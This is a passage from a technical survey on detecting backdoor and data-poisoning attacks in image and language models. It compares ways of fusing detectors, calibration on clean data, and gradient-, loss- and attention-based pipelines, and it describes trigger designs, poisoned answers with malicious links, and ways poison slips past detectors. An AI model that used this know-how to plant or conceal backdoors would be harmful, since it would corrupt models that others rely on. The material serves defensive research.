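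The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a universal detector but not detectors that work against particular attacks, and Pichler and colleagues point out that such detectors exist.

### What a combination adds

If every detector needs an assumption, a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can at least avoid relying on just one. A hybrid that flags a sample whenever any of its detectors does will miss only poison that breaks all their assumptions at once. Khaddaj and colleagues list quite different failures for earlier defences. Overlapping representations defeat clustering, hats used as triggers can defeat detectors that expect a small or simple trigger, and clean-label attacks can get past detectors that expect poison to lower accuracy on clean samples. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

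*RPP* (2026) shows a similar pattern in its comparison of many single detectors on ten image attacks. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, activation clustering caught 9.3% of the poisoned samples, while ASSET, a detector that trains a model to push poisoned and clean samples apart, caught 92.1%. Against Adaptive-Patch, activation clustering caught 91.7% and ASSET caught 55.7%. A defender running both would have a good chance against either attack.

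The false alarms make this less attractive. On Narcissus, activation clustering flagged 26.7% of the clean samples, and ASSET flagged 4.3%. If their errors were independent, flagging every sample that either detector flags would raise recall from 92.1% to 92.8% and the false-positive rate from 4.3% to almost 30%. Each detector's assumption also fails for some clean samples, so a hybrid that flags samples this way adds false alarms as well as coverage.

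Khaddaj and colleagues instead took their argument as a reason to look for a better assumption, and proposed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much adding one more sample with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on such samples. This ties the assumption to the attack's success, because a trigger that hardly changes the output makes a weak backdoor.

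The strength estimates came from 100,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack set-ups. In seven, the trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, each half contained so much poison that one more poisoned sample made no difference, and the AUROC was 0.61 until the subsets were made smaller. A search that did not know which samples were poisoned reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.96. Even a carefully chosen assumption therefore failed in one set-up until someone noticed and adjusted the method. This supports using a second detector, although the compute needed for 100,000 training runs counts against using this one.

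### Five fusion rules

A fusion rule turns several detectors' outputs into one decision. These are the common ones:

| Rule | It flags a sample when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any | At least one detector flags it | A threshold for each detector, set on clean data |
| All | Every detector flags it | The same |
| Majority | At least half of the detectors flag it | The same, and at least three detectors to differ from the two rules above |
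| Weighted sum of ranks | The weighted average of its ranks passes a threshold | Scores that all point the same way, weights, and clean data to set the threshold |
| Learned combiner | A model trained on the detectors' scores judges it to be poison | Labelled examples of attacks as well as clean data |

The first three use only yes-or-no flags, so a sample just over a threshold counts as much as one far beyond it. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) sets each detector's threshold at the same false-positive rate, then takes a majority vote, counting a tie as a detection. The paper covers inputs unlike a model's training data rather than poison, but the problem of combining scores is the same.

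A sum of ranks keeps more of the information. Raw scores can't simply be added, since a perplexity might be 40 and a squared distance 0.003. The defender therefore replaces each score with its rank r, the share of reference samples that score lower, and calculates

S(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + w_K r_K(x),

where the weights w add up to 1. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, for example, gives half the weight to a spectral rank and half to a clustering flag.

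### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a defender faces two types of attack and has two detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector A catches 95% of type 1 poison and 5% of type 2. Detector B catches 20% of type 1 and 90% of type 2. If the detectors make their errors independently, both on clean samples and within each type of poison, "any" misses a sample only when A and B both miss it. Its recall is

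1 − (1 − R_A)(1 − R_B),

which for type 1 is 1 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 96%. The same formula gives its false-positive rate. For "all", the rates are simply multiplied.

| Rule | Type 1 caught | Type 2 caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| B alone | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| Any, independent errors | 96% | 90.5% | 1.99% |
| All, independent errors | 19% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| Any, fully overlapping misses | 95% | 90% | 1% to 2% |

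In a dataset of 100,000 samples with 125 of each type of poison, the "any" rule would catch about 233 of the 250 poisoned samples and raise about 1,985 false alarms. The "all" rule would catch 29 and raise 10. Requiring agreement is a poor choice for specialized detectors like these. It suits detectors that catch the same poison but raise different false alarms. Two such detectors, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would together have 90% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate.

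The last row of the table assumes that the weaker detector on each type catches only samples that the stronger one also catches. The hybrid would then lose its extra point on type 1 and half point on type 2, but it would still cover both types because A and B specialise in different ones.

That benefit also disappears if both detectors specialise in the same type. Suppose B is replaced with a detector C that, like A, catches 95% of type 1 and 5% of type 2. If A and C miss samples independently, the "any" rule catches 99.75% of type 1 and 9.75% of type 2. If they miss exactly the same samples, it catches no more than A does alone, and the false-positive rate may still double.

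Real detectors are likely to fall between fully independent and fully redundant. Novello and colleagues examined 28 scores and found that some carried complementary information while others were redundant. Poison detectors may also overlap if one uses last-layer gradients, which contain some of the same information as the loss and the activations.

Detectors can overlap in what they catch without overlapping in their false alarms. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined five text detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an agent reads. This task differs from detecting poisoned training data, but the paper reports results for two of the rules. The best single detector caught 27.7% of the malicious text on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.11%. The "any" rule caught 30.8% with a false-positive rate of 1.70%, and a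 majority vote caught 5.9% with no false alarms. The false-positive rate under "any" was almost exactly the sum of the five separate rates, while its recall was far below the sum of their recalls. The detectors mostly caught the same malicious text but flagged different innocent text, which is the worst case for "any".

### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

The worked example makes the "any" rule look better than it is, because the hybrid has nearly twice as many false alarms as either detector alone. Detector A could also catch more poison by itself if the defender lowered its threshold until its false-positive rate matched the hybrid's 1.99%.

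How much more depends on the shape of the scores. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for clean samples and for each type of poison. At a false-positive rate of 1.99%, A alone would then catch about 97% of type 1, compared with the hybrid's 96%, so the hybrid's apparent gain on type 1 would come entirely from its extra false alarms.

A fair comparison fixes the total false-positive rate, say at 1%, and tightens both detectors until the hybrid meets it. With independent errors, each can then flag about 0.5% of clean samples. Under the same bell curves, "any" catches about 93% of type 1 and 85% of type 2. This is slightly worse than using the detector suited to the attack but far better than using the other one, so the hybrid helps a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming. A redundant detector doesn't offer this benefit. If A and C miss the same samples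 but raise separate false alarms, tightening both to stay within 1% cuts recall on type 1 from 95% to 92%.

*Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that plain "any" and "all" rules can make results worse when the detectors differ greatly in quality. Choosing the thresholds together, at a fixed false-positive rate, avoids this because, under "any", the defender can always set a weak detector's threshold so high that it never flags anything, and the combined result is then the same as the stronger detector's alone.

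*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) compares a combination of scores from several layers of an image classifier with three single scores, allowing each method to flag 10% of familiar images. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the best single score caught 92% to 96% of unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset they came from, and the combination caught 97% to 98%. For a second network, one single score ranged from 42% to 97%, while the combination stayed between 95% and 98%. Most of the benefit was in avoiding bad results. The unfamiliar images came from different datasets, though, and nobody had designed them to blend in, as an attacker might with poison.

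### Calibrating on clean data

Fixing a false-positive rate requires samples that the defender knows to be clean. A common method gives each new sample x a conformal p-value,

p(x) = (1 + number of clean reference samples scoring at least s(x)) / (1 + n),

where n is the size of the reference set. Flagging x when p(x) ≤ 0.01 keeps the average false-positive rate at or below 1%, provided new clean samples come from the same distribution as the reference set. The calculation works for any score, which also makes it a convenient way to put losses, distances and gradient norms on one scale.

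With n clean samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.1% needs at least 999. Researchers often assume far fewer. *SCR* (2026), for example, gives detectors that need clean data 30 samples per class by default. A defender who calibrates each class separately with 30 samples can't get a p-value below about 3.2%. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) cautions that even a small clean dataset may be unavailable in practice, or may itself be corrupted.

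Poison hidden in the reference set usually makes a detector flag too few samples. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference samples are secretly poisoned, and the score always ranks poison above clean data. At a threshold of 1%, the detector flags a new sample only if no more than nine reference samples score as high. A new poisoned sample must therefore be among the ten highest of 51 poisoned ones, so recall is about 20%, compared with 100% if the reference set were clean.

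Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found this loss of detections across nine datasets. Deleting the highest-scoring reference samples without checking them overcorrects, because some are clean, and raises the false-positive rate above its target. In their method, a person checks a small number of the highest scorers, such as 50, and only confirmed outliers are removed. This would help less with clean-label poison, which looks correct to a person. Their analysis also assumes that outliers tend to score high. Hidden outliers that score low can push the false-positive rate above its target.

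Calibrating each detector separately does not calibrate the hybrid. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets three detectors to a 5% false-positive rate each and flags a sample if any of them flags it. The paper notes that the separate thresholds guarantee nothing about the three together. The combined false-positive rate could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how much the detectors' false positives overlap.

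Votes are even more sensitive to overlap. If four detectors each falsely flag 1% of clean samples and their errors are independent, only 0.06% of clean samples will get two or more flags. If all four falsely flag the same samples, the rate is 1%, about 17 times as high. *VSCOUT* (2026) uses a two-out-of-four vote to find outliers in industrial monitoring data. Two of its indicators tend to fire together, so its method checks the overall false-flag rate on clean data as well as calculating it.

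There is also a rule that keeps to the limit whatever the overlap. Dividing a 1% allowance equally among K detectors is enough, because the total can't exceed the sum of the parts. Magesh and colleagues use a variation that lets moderate alarms support one another. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the sample if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (C·K), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K),

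where α is the total allowed rate and ε is a small safety margin for the finite reference set. One very small p-value is enough, but so are several fairly small ones. The price is that C makes every threshold stricter, by a factor of at least 2.3 with five detectors.

### When adding scores hides the poison

A weighted sum works only if a higher score is always more suspicious. Loss doesn't meet this condition, since poison can have an unusually high or low loss. Suppose a defender adds a sample's loss to its distance from the class centre, after rescaling both so that clean samples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One attack produces samples with a loss of +3 and a distance of +3, for a sum of 6. Another produces samples that the model learns very quickly, with a loss of −3 and a distance of +3. Their sum is 0, the same as an average clean sample, even though both scores are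 extreme. Subtracting the loss would catch the second attack but give samples from the first a score of 0.

Magesh and colleagues give a similar example with two independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution on clean data. If an unfamiliar input shifts one score by +1 and the other by −1, their sum has the same distribution as on clean data, so a test on the sum flags these inputs only at its false-positive rate. The remedy is to treat very high and very low losses as two separate alarms. Each alarm then gets only part of the allowed false positives, which reduces recall somewhat.

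Adding the scores works better than "any" when many detectors each give the same sample a slightly high score. For example, if both scores shift by +1, then at a total false-positive rate of 1%, a single score catches about 9% of such inputs, "any" catches about 11%, and the sum catches about 18%. "Any" works better when one score is very high and the others are not.

Averaging ranks works badly when only one detector picks out a poisoned sample. Suppose one of five detectors ranks the sample above 99.9% of clean ones, while the other four rank it exactly in the middle. Its average rank is 0.60. If the detectors rank clean samples independently, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag about 22% of the clean data. Using the highest rank instead would catch it with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. A compromise is to sum −log p across the detectors, where p is the fraction of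 clean samples ranked at least as high. This gives extreme values more weight than averaging ranks does, and would catch the sample with a false-positive rate of about 3.6%.

Aggarwal (2013), in *Outlier Ensembles*, calls this problem dilution and considers it especially serious for outliers, because most detectors may miss a difficult one. Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because the highest of many scores can be large by chance. This affects every sample, so it matters more for setting a threshold than for ranking samples.

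Adding detectors for variety can make dilution worse. *Less is More* (2015) points out that combining classifiers works when each is better than chance and their errors are uncorrelated, but that an outlier detector may well be worse than chance on the kind of outlier present. A useless detector disagrees with the good ones, so a procedure that selects for disagreement tends to pick it.

### Learning the rule from examples

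A learned combiner could avoid some of these problems by finding out which combinations of scores indicate poison. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, worked out the best possible rule for yes-or-no flags. Two detectors can produce four patterns: neither flags, only A flags, only B flags, or both do. For each pattern y, the defender calculates

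ℓ(y) = P(y | poisoned) / P(y | clean),

then flags the patterns with the highest ratios first and stops when the allowed false positives run out. No other rule based on the same flags has higher recall at that false-positive rate.

If the detectors are better than chance and their errors are independent, "any" and "all" are both among these best rules, each at its own false-positive rate. If their errors are correlated, a second flag can weaken the evidence, which no vote with positive weights can express. Barreno and colleagues give an example in which one detector flags 70% of positives and 20% of negatives, and a second, slightly better than chance, flags 42.5% and 40%. A flag from the first detector alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.75, compared with 3.25 for flags from both. They also show that combining detectors gains nothing if one detector's flags are always a subset of the other's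 and the evidence grows stronger with each added flag. In that case, the defender does just as well by choosing between the two.

P(y | poisoned) is hard to estimate. Clean data is enough to estimate the ratio's denominator, but the numerator requires examples of poison and depends on the attack. In the worked example, a flag from B alone is 86 times as common among type 2 poison as among clean samples, but no more common among type 1 poison. A defender can plant known attacks in a copy of the dataset and learn from those, but the resulting rule will reflect the attacks the defender thought of.

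Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of text from one prompt-injection attack at a time. After training on an attack that uses malicious forum posts, it caught 90% of new examples of that attack but no examples of the other attacks. This was a single detector, but a combiner trained on one kind of poison runs the same risk. Learning the fusion rule replaces the hand-made assumption with the assumption that the next attack will resemble the training examples.

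## Detectors that feed one signal into another

The fusion rules above combine detectors that each examine every sample separately. A pipeline instead uses the output of one step as the input to the next. Some pipelines calculate one signal for every sample and then look for a pattern in it, such as a cluster of similar gradients. Others use a quick test to pick out suspect samples and run a second test only on those. Both designs can make a faint trace of poisoning much easier to detect, but if the trace isn't in the signal the pipeline starts from, the later steps can't detect it.

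### Three patterns to look for in gradients

A per-sample gradient can contain millions of numbers, so a detector needs some way to turn it into a decision. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, did this with the spectral score. They reasoned that outliers can only change a model much if their gradients are large and systematically point the same way. Such outliers add a lot of variance along one direction. Their method, SEVER, has four steps:

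1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient for the trained model, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score each gradient as the spectral method scores representations, by its squared distance from the average along the direction of greatest variance.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, train again on the rest, and repeat.

Suppose a share ε of the data consists of arbitrary outliers, and the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Under some further conditions, SEVER will probably end at a model whose average gradient on clean data is at most a constant times σ√ε. This guarantee limits how far the outliers can pull the model, because ordinary training on clean data aims for an average gradient of zero. The limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, whereas the error of most simpler methods grows with that number.

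Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on simple linear models, against attacks meant to raise the overall error. They measured the models' error after filtering, rather than the recall of poisoned samples. One test used a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails. With 1% outliers, the most damaging attack raised the error from 3% to 7.3% with SEVER, and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences. One of those defences removed the samples whose gradients were furthest from the average, which amounts to SEVER without the spectral step.

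With 3% outliers, SEVER's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. The model had classified some of the outliers correctly, so their loss and gradient were zero and SEVER could not detect them. After SEVER removed other outliers and retrained, the model began to misclassify the undetected ones, and their scores rose sharply. Six of 48 attacks exploited this when SEVER ran for two rounds. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six.

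The defender still has to decide how many samples to remove. In the regression tests, SEVER removed a fraction ε/2 of the data in each of four rounds, in total about twice as many samples as there were outliers. Even if it had caught every outlier, about half of the samples it removed would have been clean.

Besides a shared direction, poisoned samples can form a cluster in their gradients. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a detector that uses this pattern to screen question-and-answer data before a language model is fine-tuned on it. GraCeFul takes each sample's gradient at the model's output layer, which for Llama-2-7B is a table of about 131 million numbers. A discrete cosine transform rewrites this table as a sum of slow and fast waves. GraCeFul keeps the slowest 1/64 of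 the waves, compresses them to 32 numbers per sample, splits the samples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues credit the frequency transform with separating poisoned samples from clean ones, because models learn backdoors and ordinary answers at different speeds in frequency space. But a standard cosine transform only rotates the data, so it preserves all distances and angles between gradients. Any benefit for clustering must therefore come from discarding the high-frequency components.

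GraCeFul performed very well in the setting where it was tested. The poisoned samples made up 10% of each dataset and contained rare words, a fixed sentence, or a pair of words in different parts of the prompt. Their answers were correct but ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. Without a defence, these backdoors worked 82% to 99% of the time on Llama-2-7B. After GraCeFul filtered the data, they never worked on any of the four datasets. Its recall was at least 98% on three datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, and the published scores imply almost no false alarms. CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal states, caught every poisoned sample, but only 14% to 54% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

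Some clean-label attacks leave the opposite pattern. The attacker slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that many of the altered images contribute nothing. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 500 poisoned images, 8% of them were enough for the attack when the model trained from scratch. The share was about 90% in transfer learning, where only the last layer of an existing model trains on the new data.

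The poisoned images that make an attack succeed have gradients close to the one that would make the model misclassify the target. But each is made from a different original, so its gradient takes a different path there during training. Early on, these gradients become unlike those of their class and unlike one another. Yang and colleagues' detector, EPIC, therefore looks for samples with isolated gradients. After training the model for a while on all the data, EPIC picks medoids in each class at regular intervals. These are samples chosen so that each remaining sample's gradient is close to that of at least one medoid, and they make up 10% to 30% of the data. EPIC assigns each remaining sample to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no samples assigned to it.

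On CIFAR-10, the Gradient Matching attack succeeded in 45% of trials against an undefended model. With medoids set to 10% of the data, EPIC cut this to 2.3%, while test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. With medoids at 20%, the attack succeeded in 1.0% of trials and test accuracy was 89.7%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate to 10% and 11%, respectively. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping the samples with the highest loss or lowest model confidence. Both rules removed more clean samples than EPIC did and failed to eliminate the images that made the attack work.

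EPIC reduced accuracy much more in another group's tests. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) compared it with the group's own defence in transfer learning. EPIC stopped all three attacks every time, but accuracy fell from 89% on clean data to between 70% and 74% with the smaller sets of medoids, and to between 16% and 33% with the largest. Guessing would score 10%, so an attack's failure against a model with such low accuracy is weak evidence that EPIC found the poison.

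In Yang and colleagues' own transfer-learning tests, accuracy hardly changed. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Yang and colleagues trained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which the rest of the model had already learned from. De Gaspari and colleagues used only 50 new images per class, a more realistic use of transfer learning. Losing a few images matters more in such a small set, and new images probably have more varied gradients, so more of them look isolated. Repeated checks also increase the loss. If each one dropped 2% of the remaining clean images, 50 checks would remove 64% of the original clean images.

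SEVER, GraCeFul and EPIC all use gradients but make conflicting assumptions about them. Backdoor samples that share a trigger and an answer tend to have similar gradients, which suits GraCeFul. EPIC could keep such samples, because they would be assigned to one another's medoids. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to produce clusters of poison to get past EPIC, but a simple backdoor may do this without the attacker trying. Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor they tested, was also the attack EPIC handled worst. EPIC reduced its success rate from 79% to 12%, and those of the other attacks in the same set of results to 1% or less.

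### Loss over the course of training

A sample's loss at one point in training is an ambiguous signal because poisoned samples can have a high or low loss, depending on the attack. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues found that when the trigger was an ordinary patch, the average loss on poisoned pictures stayed below that on clean ones throughout training. It was often higher when the backdoor worked only on pictures from one class, and always higher with Narcissus, the clean-label attack mentioned earlier. A rule that flags samples with a low loss early in training would do badly against the last two attacks.

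Their detector, Telltale, uses the way each sample's loss moves:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record every sample's loss after each pass.
2. Discard the record from before the model converged, and keep the losses from a set number of further passes.
3. Compress each remaining curve with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the curve by the strength and timing of its fluctuations at each frequency.
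5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups samples in dense regions and can return a single cluster if the data has only one.

The Fourier step can pick up differences that an average would hide. A loss that alternates between 0 and 0.2 has the same average as one that stays at 0.1, but a different frequency pattern. Telltale uses the strength and timing of each frequency as separate measurements, so its Fourier step, unlike the cosine transform in GraCeFul, changes which samples are close together.

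Gao and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of attacks. Some of their results were:

| Data and attack | Share poisoned | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, warped pictures | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that works on one class | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Film reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
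| Estimating age from faces, patch trigger | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

In the Narcissus test, only 25 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Telltale caught 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean images, so its precision was roughly 7%.

The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate of at most 0.61%, but the rate was higher in three experiments with the full method. Telltale flagged 0.75% of the clean images in an ImageNet test, 1.24% of the samples in a dataset with no poison, and 1.97% of the clean samples when the attack was designed to make poisoned and clean representations overlap. The rate on the unpoisoned dataset was still far below ASSET's 37%.

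Gao and colleagues did not report how often the attacks succeed after filtering. They examined the 67 poisoned pictures that Telltale missed in the warping attack and found that the backdoored model did not put 40 of them in the attacker's class. They regard those 40 as harmless. The other 27 may or may not be enough to preserve the backdoor.

Telltale would be hard to use on a large language model. In the Narcissus test, the model made 400 passes through the data, and Telltale used only the last 20 or so. Other CIFAR-10 tests took between 30 and 150 passes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for three passes, which is too few for a loss curve to show any frequency pattern. The text models in the Telltale tests were small classifiers that need little compute to train for longer.

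### Attention that settles on the trigger

Models that answer questions about pictures offer another internal signal. As such a model produces each word, it gives every patch of the picture an attention weight, which determines how much that patch contributes to the next step of the calculation. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, noticed that in a backdoored model these weights tend to concentrate on the trigger. They measured this with entropy. If aₜ is the share of attention on patch t, the entropy is

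H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ.

LLaVA-1.5, one of the models used, divides a picture into 576 patches. The entropy of its attention is about 6.4 if the attention is spread evenly over all the patches, about 3.9 if half of it falls on one patch and the rest is spread evenly, and zero if all of it falls on one patch.

Their detector, called Believe Your Eyes or BYE, fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and calculates the entropy for each sample at every layer, as the model begins its answer. Not every layer is informative. For each one, BYE therefore fits a mixture of two bell curves to the samples' entropies and calculates how far apart the curves are:

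separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are their means and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. BYE keeps the layers with a separation of at least 2 and averages each sample's entropy over them. It then fits two bell curves to these averages, removes the samples in the group with lower entropy and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest.

To test BYE, Rong and colleagues added a small black square to 10% of the pictures in four datasets and gave every altered picture the same answer. BYE's recall ranged from 80% to 99.8%, and its precision was at least 92%, which implies that it flagged fewer than 1% of the clean samples. For LLaVA, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 83–99.9% to at most 1.4%. For a second model, InternVL2.5, 7% to 12% of attacks still succeeded after filtering.

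Recall does not explain the difference in attack success. On a set of satellite images, BYE missed only about two of 1,000 poisoned samples for InternVL2.5 (99.8% recall), yet the attack still worked 7% of the time. On a captioning dataset, BYE missed nearly 200 of 1,000 poisoned samples for LLaVA, but the attack worked only 1.4% of the time. The remaining successes for InternVL2.5 may have a cause other than missed poison.

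BYE also caught 89% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker scattered several patches over each one, although its precision fell to 79%. All the triggers in these tests were patches. BYE would probably do worse against a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, because such a trigger doesn't concentrate the model's attention in one place.

### A filter before the clustering

The pipelines described so far run every calculation on every sample. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that sets most samples aside after the first step. It is designed for text in which the attacker has added a malicious sentence to an otherwise normal answer, such as a translation that ends with "Get out of my way!".

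The first step gives each prompt to a small reference model, which writes its own answer. The detector splits the dataset's answer into short sentences and, for each one, calculates the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the reference answer. If the lowest share is below a threshold, the detector flags the sample as suspicious. It scores sentences separately because one bad sentence would hardly change the overlap for a long text. Like a log-likelihood ratio, this step compares the data with what a trusted model would produce, and it has the same weakness if the reference model was trained on data from the same attacker.

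A poor reference model also makes clean samples look suspicious, so the second step is meant to identify them and keep them in the data. It represents each suspicious answer by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other answers, and groups the answers with k-means. Poisoned answers lie close together because they contain the same malicious sentence, while clean ones vary. The detector therefore treats the most spread-out cluster as clean and removes the other clusters.

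The filter helps the clustering by raising the share of poisoned samples. Suppose 1% of 100,000 samples are poisoned, and the filter marks 98% of them as suspicious, along with 10% of the clean samples. The clustering step then receives 980 poisoned and 9,900 clean samples, so the poisoned share rises from 1% to 9%. In the earlier rough calculation, k-means needed more than about 2.6% poison to put it in its own cluster. The clustering step also has only about a ninth as many samples to process. Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that clustering a whole dataset can run out of memory and give unstable results.

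Tests of the detector used two sets of Chinese–English translations, with rare words, pairs of interjections or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. It caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples with a false-positive rate of 0.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 80–92% to zero. ONION caught all the poisoned samples with rare-word triggers but also flagged 77% to 85% of the clean samples.

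The same paper tried GraCeFul on 10,000 samples from each set, with less poison than in Wu and colleagues' tests:

| Dataset and trigger | GraCeFul's recall | False-positive rate | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT, rare words | 49% | 2.3% | 79% |
| IWSLT, interjections | 34% | 4.0% | 87% |
| IWSLT, sentence structure | 98% | 3.8% | 0% |
| WMT, rare words | 84% | 4.3% | 62% |
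| WMT, interjections | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |
| WMT, sentence structure | 99% | 4.3% | 0% |

These results come from a competitor, but they show that GraCeFul's near-perfect scores do not carry over to every task. They also show that an attack can still work after most of the poison is removed. On the WMT translations with rare words, GraCeFul removed 84% of the poison, but the attack still worked 62% of the time.

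The translation results for Chen, Zhang and colleagues' own detector depend on a fairly obvious kind of poison. The first step requires a sentence that the reference model wouldn't write, and the second requires many poisoned answers with the same wording. If an attacker spreads a preference thinly over ordinary answers, the poisoned data has neither property. For example, the reference model would probably also answer a temperature conversion with "59°", so the detector would keep that sample without sending it to the clustering step.

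### Which steps make the difference

Several of these papers tested their pipelines with a step removed or replaced. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only if both do.

| Pipeline | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GraCeFul | Gradients from the first attention layer instead of the output layer | Attack success rises from 0% to between 60% and 99% |
| GraCeFul | K-means or spectral clustering instead of hierarchical clustering | Attack success stays at 0% |
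| Telltale | Whole loss curve instead of the part after convergence | Recall falls from 99.9% to 90.2%; false positives rise from 0.17% to 2.1% |
| Telltale | No compression | Recall 85.2%; false positives 35.3% |
| Telltale | No Fourier transform | Recall 83.3%; false positives 40.1% |
| Telltale | Neither of these | Recall 68.5%; false positives 47.1% |
| BYE | All layers instead of selected ones | Precision falls from 98.8% to 48.1%; recall hardly changes |
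| BYE | K-means instead of two bell curves | F1 changes by 3.3 points or less |
| BYE | A fixed entropy threshold instead of clustering | F1 falls from between 87% and 99.6% to between 27% and 72% |

The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference on poisoned data, as long as the earlier steps had separated the samples well. The source of the signal and the amount of noise removed before clustering mattered more. Most of the benefit in Telltale and BYE was fewer false alarms. Without layer selection, for example, BYE found just as much poison but also flagged many clean samples.

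The clustering algorithm matters more when the dataset may be clean. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means, Telltale still caught 97% of the poison in a poisoned dataset, but it flagged 51% of the samples in a clean one because k-means had to return two clusters. GraCeFul could have the same problem because it always splits the data in two and discards the smaller part. BYE is partly protected because it can stop if no layer shows two well-separated groups, but this check is sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3 made BYE find no usable layers in a dataset that was 10% poisoned, so finding none does not prove that a dataset is clean.

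### Why a pipeline is not a vote

These experiments show that the steps of a pipeline can improve each other's results, but they do not compare a pipeline with separate detectors that vote. If the second step examines only the samples that the first one flags, the pipeline removes a sample only when both steps flag it, as under the "all" rule, so it can never catch more poison than the first step does. The second step may still do better than it would alone, because a larger share of the samples it examines is poisoned.

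In the earlier example, detector A caught 5% of type 2 poison and detector B caught 90%. If B checked only the samples A had flagged, the pipeline would catch at most 5% of type 2, even if the filtering improved B enough to catch all the poison it checked. The "any" rule caught 90.5% because B also checked the samples A had missed.

GraCeFul and Telltale keep every sample until clustering but discard some of the information about each one. Once a pipeline has reduced each sample to its gradient, later steps can't distinguish two samples with the same gradient. If a poisoned sample's gradient looks ordinary, clustering can't recover a difference in its text or activations. SEVER can partly avoid this limit because it retrains and recalculates the gradients of every sample it has kept, which is how its third round found outliers that had not shown up in the first. This works only if removing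 some of the poison changes the gradients of the rest.

A defender who wants both sharper signals and wider coverage could run several pipelines side by side and flag whatever any of them flags. Because the pipelines have low false-positive rates on some tasks, this would flag fewer clean samples there than combining cruder detectors the same way. But GraCeFul and EPIC both rely on gradients from the end of the network, so they would probably miss the same samples if those gradients looked normal, even though GraCeFul looks for clusters and EPIC looks for isolated samples. The reference-model filter starts from the text itself, so it would have a better chance of catching what GraCeFul misses.

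## The case for one better signal

Under the "any" rule, each extra detector adds false alarms and computing time, which is worthwhile only if the existing detector misses enough poison. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 samples contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and one detector catches 990 of them. A second detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 10 more, and it might flag another 990 clean samples. Some researchers therefore prefer to improve one signal until the others become redundant. Khaddaj and colleagues tried this with feature strength, which required 100,000 training runs, but more recent attempts need far less computation.

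### The spectral entropy of a gradient

*GradSentry* presents a detector that gives each fine-tuning sample a single score. A sample's gradient at a language model's output layer is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry in the model's internal representation. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If one pattern is much stronger than the rest, the sample would change the weights mainly in one way. If many patterns are about equally strong, the change is spread out. GradSentry measures this spread in five steps:

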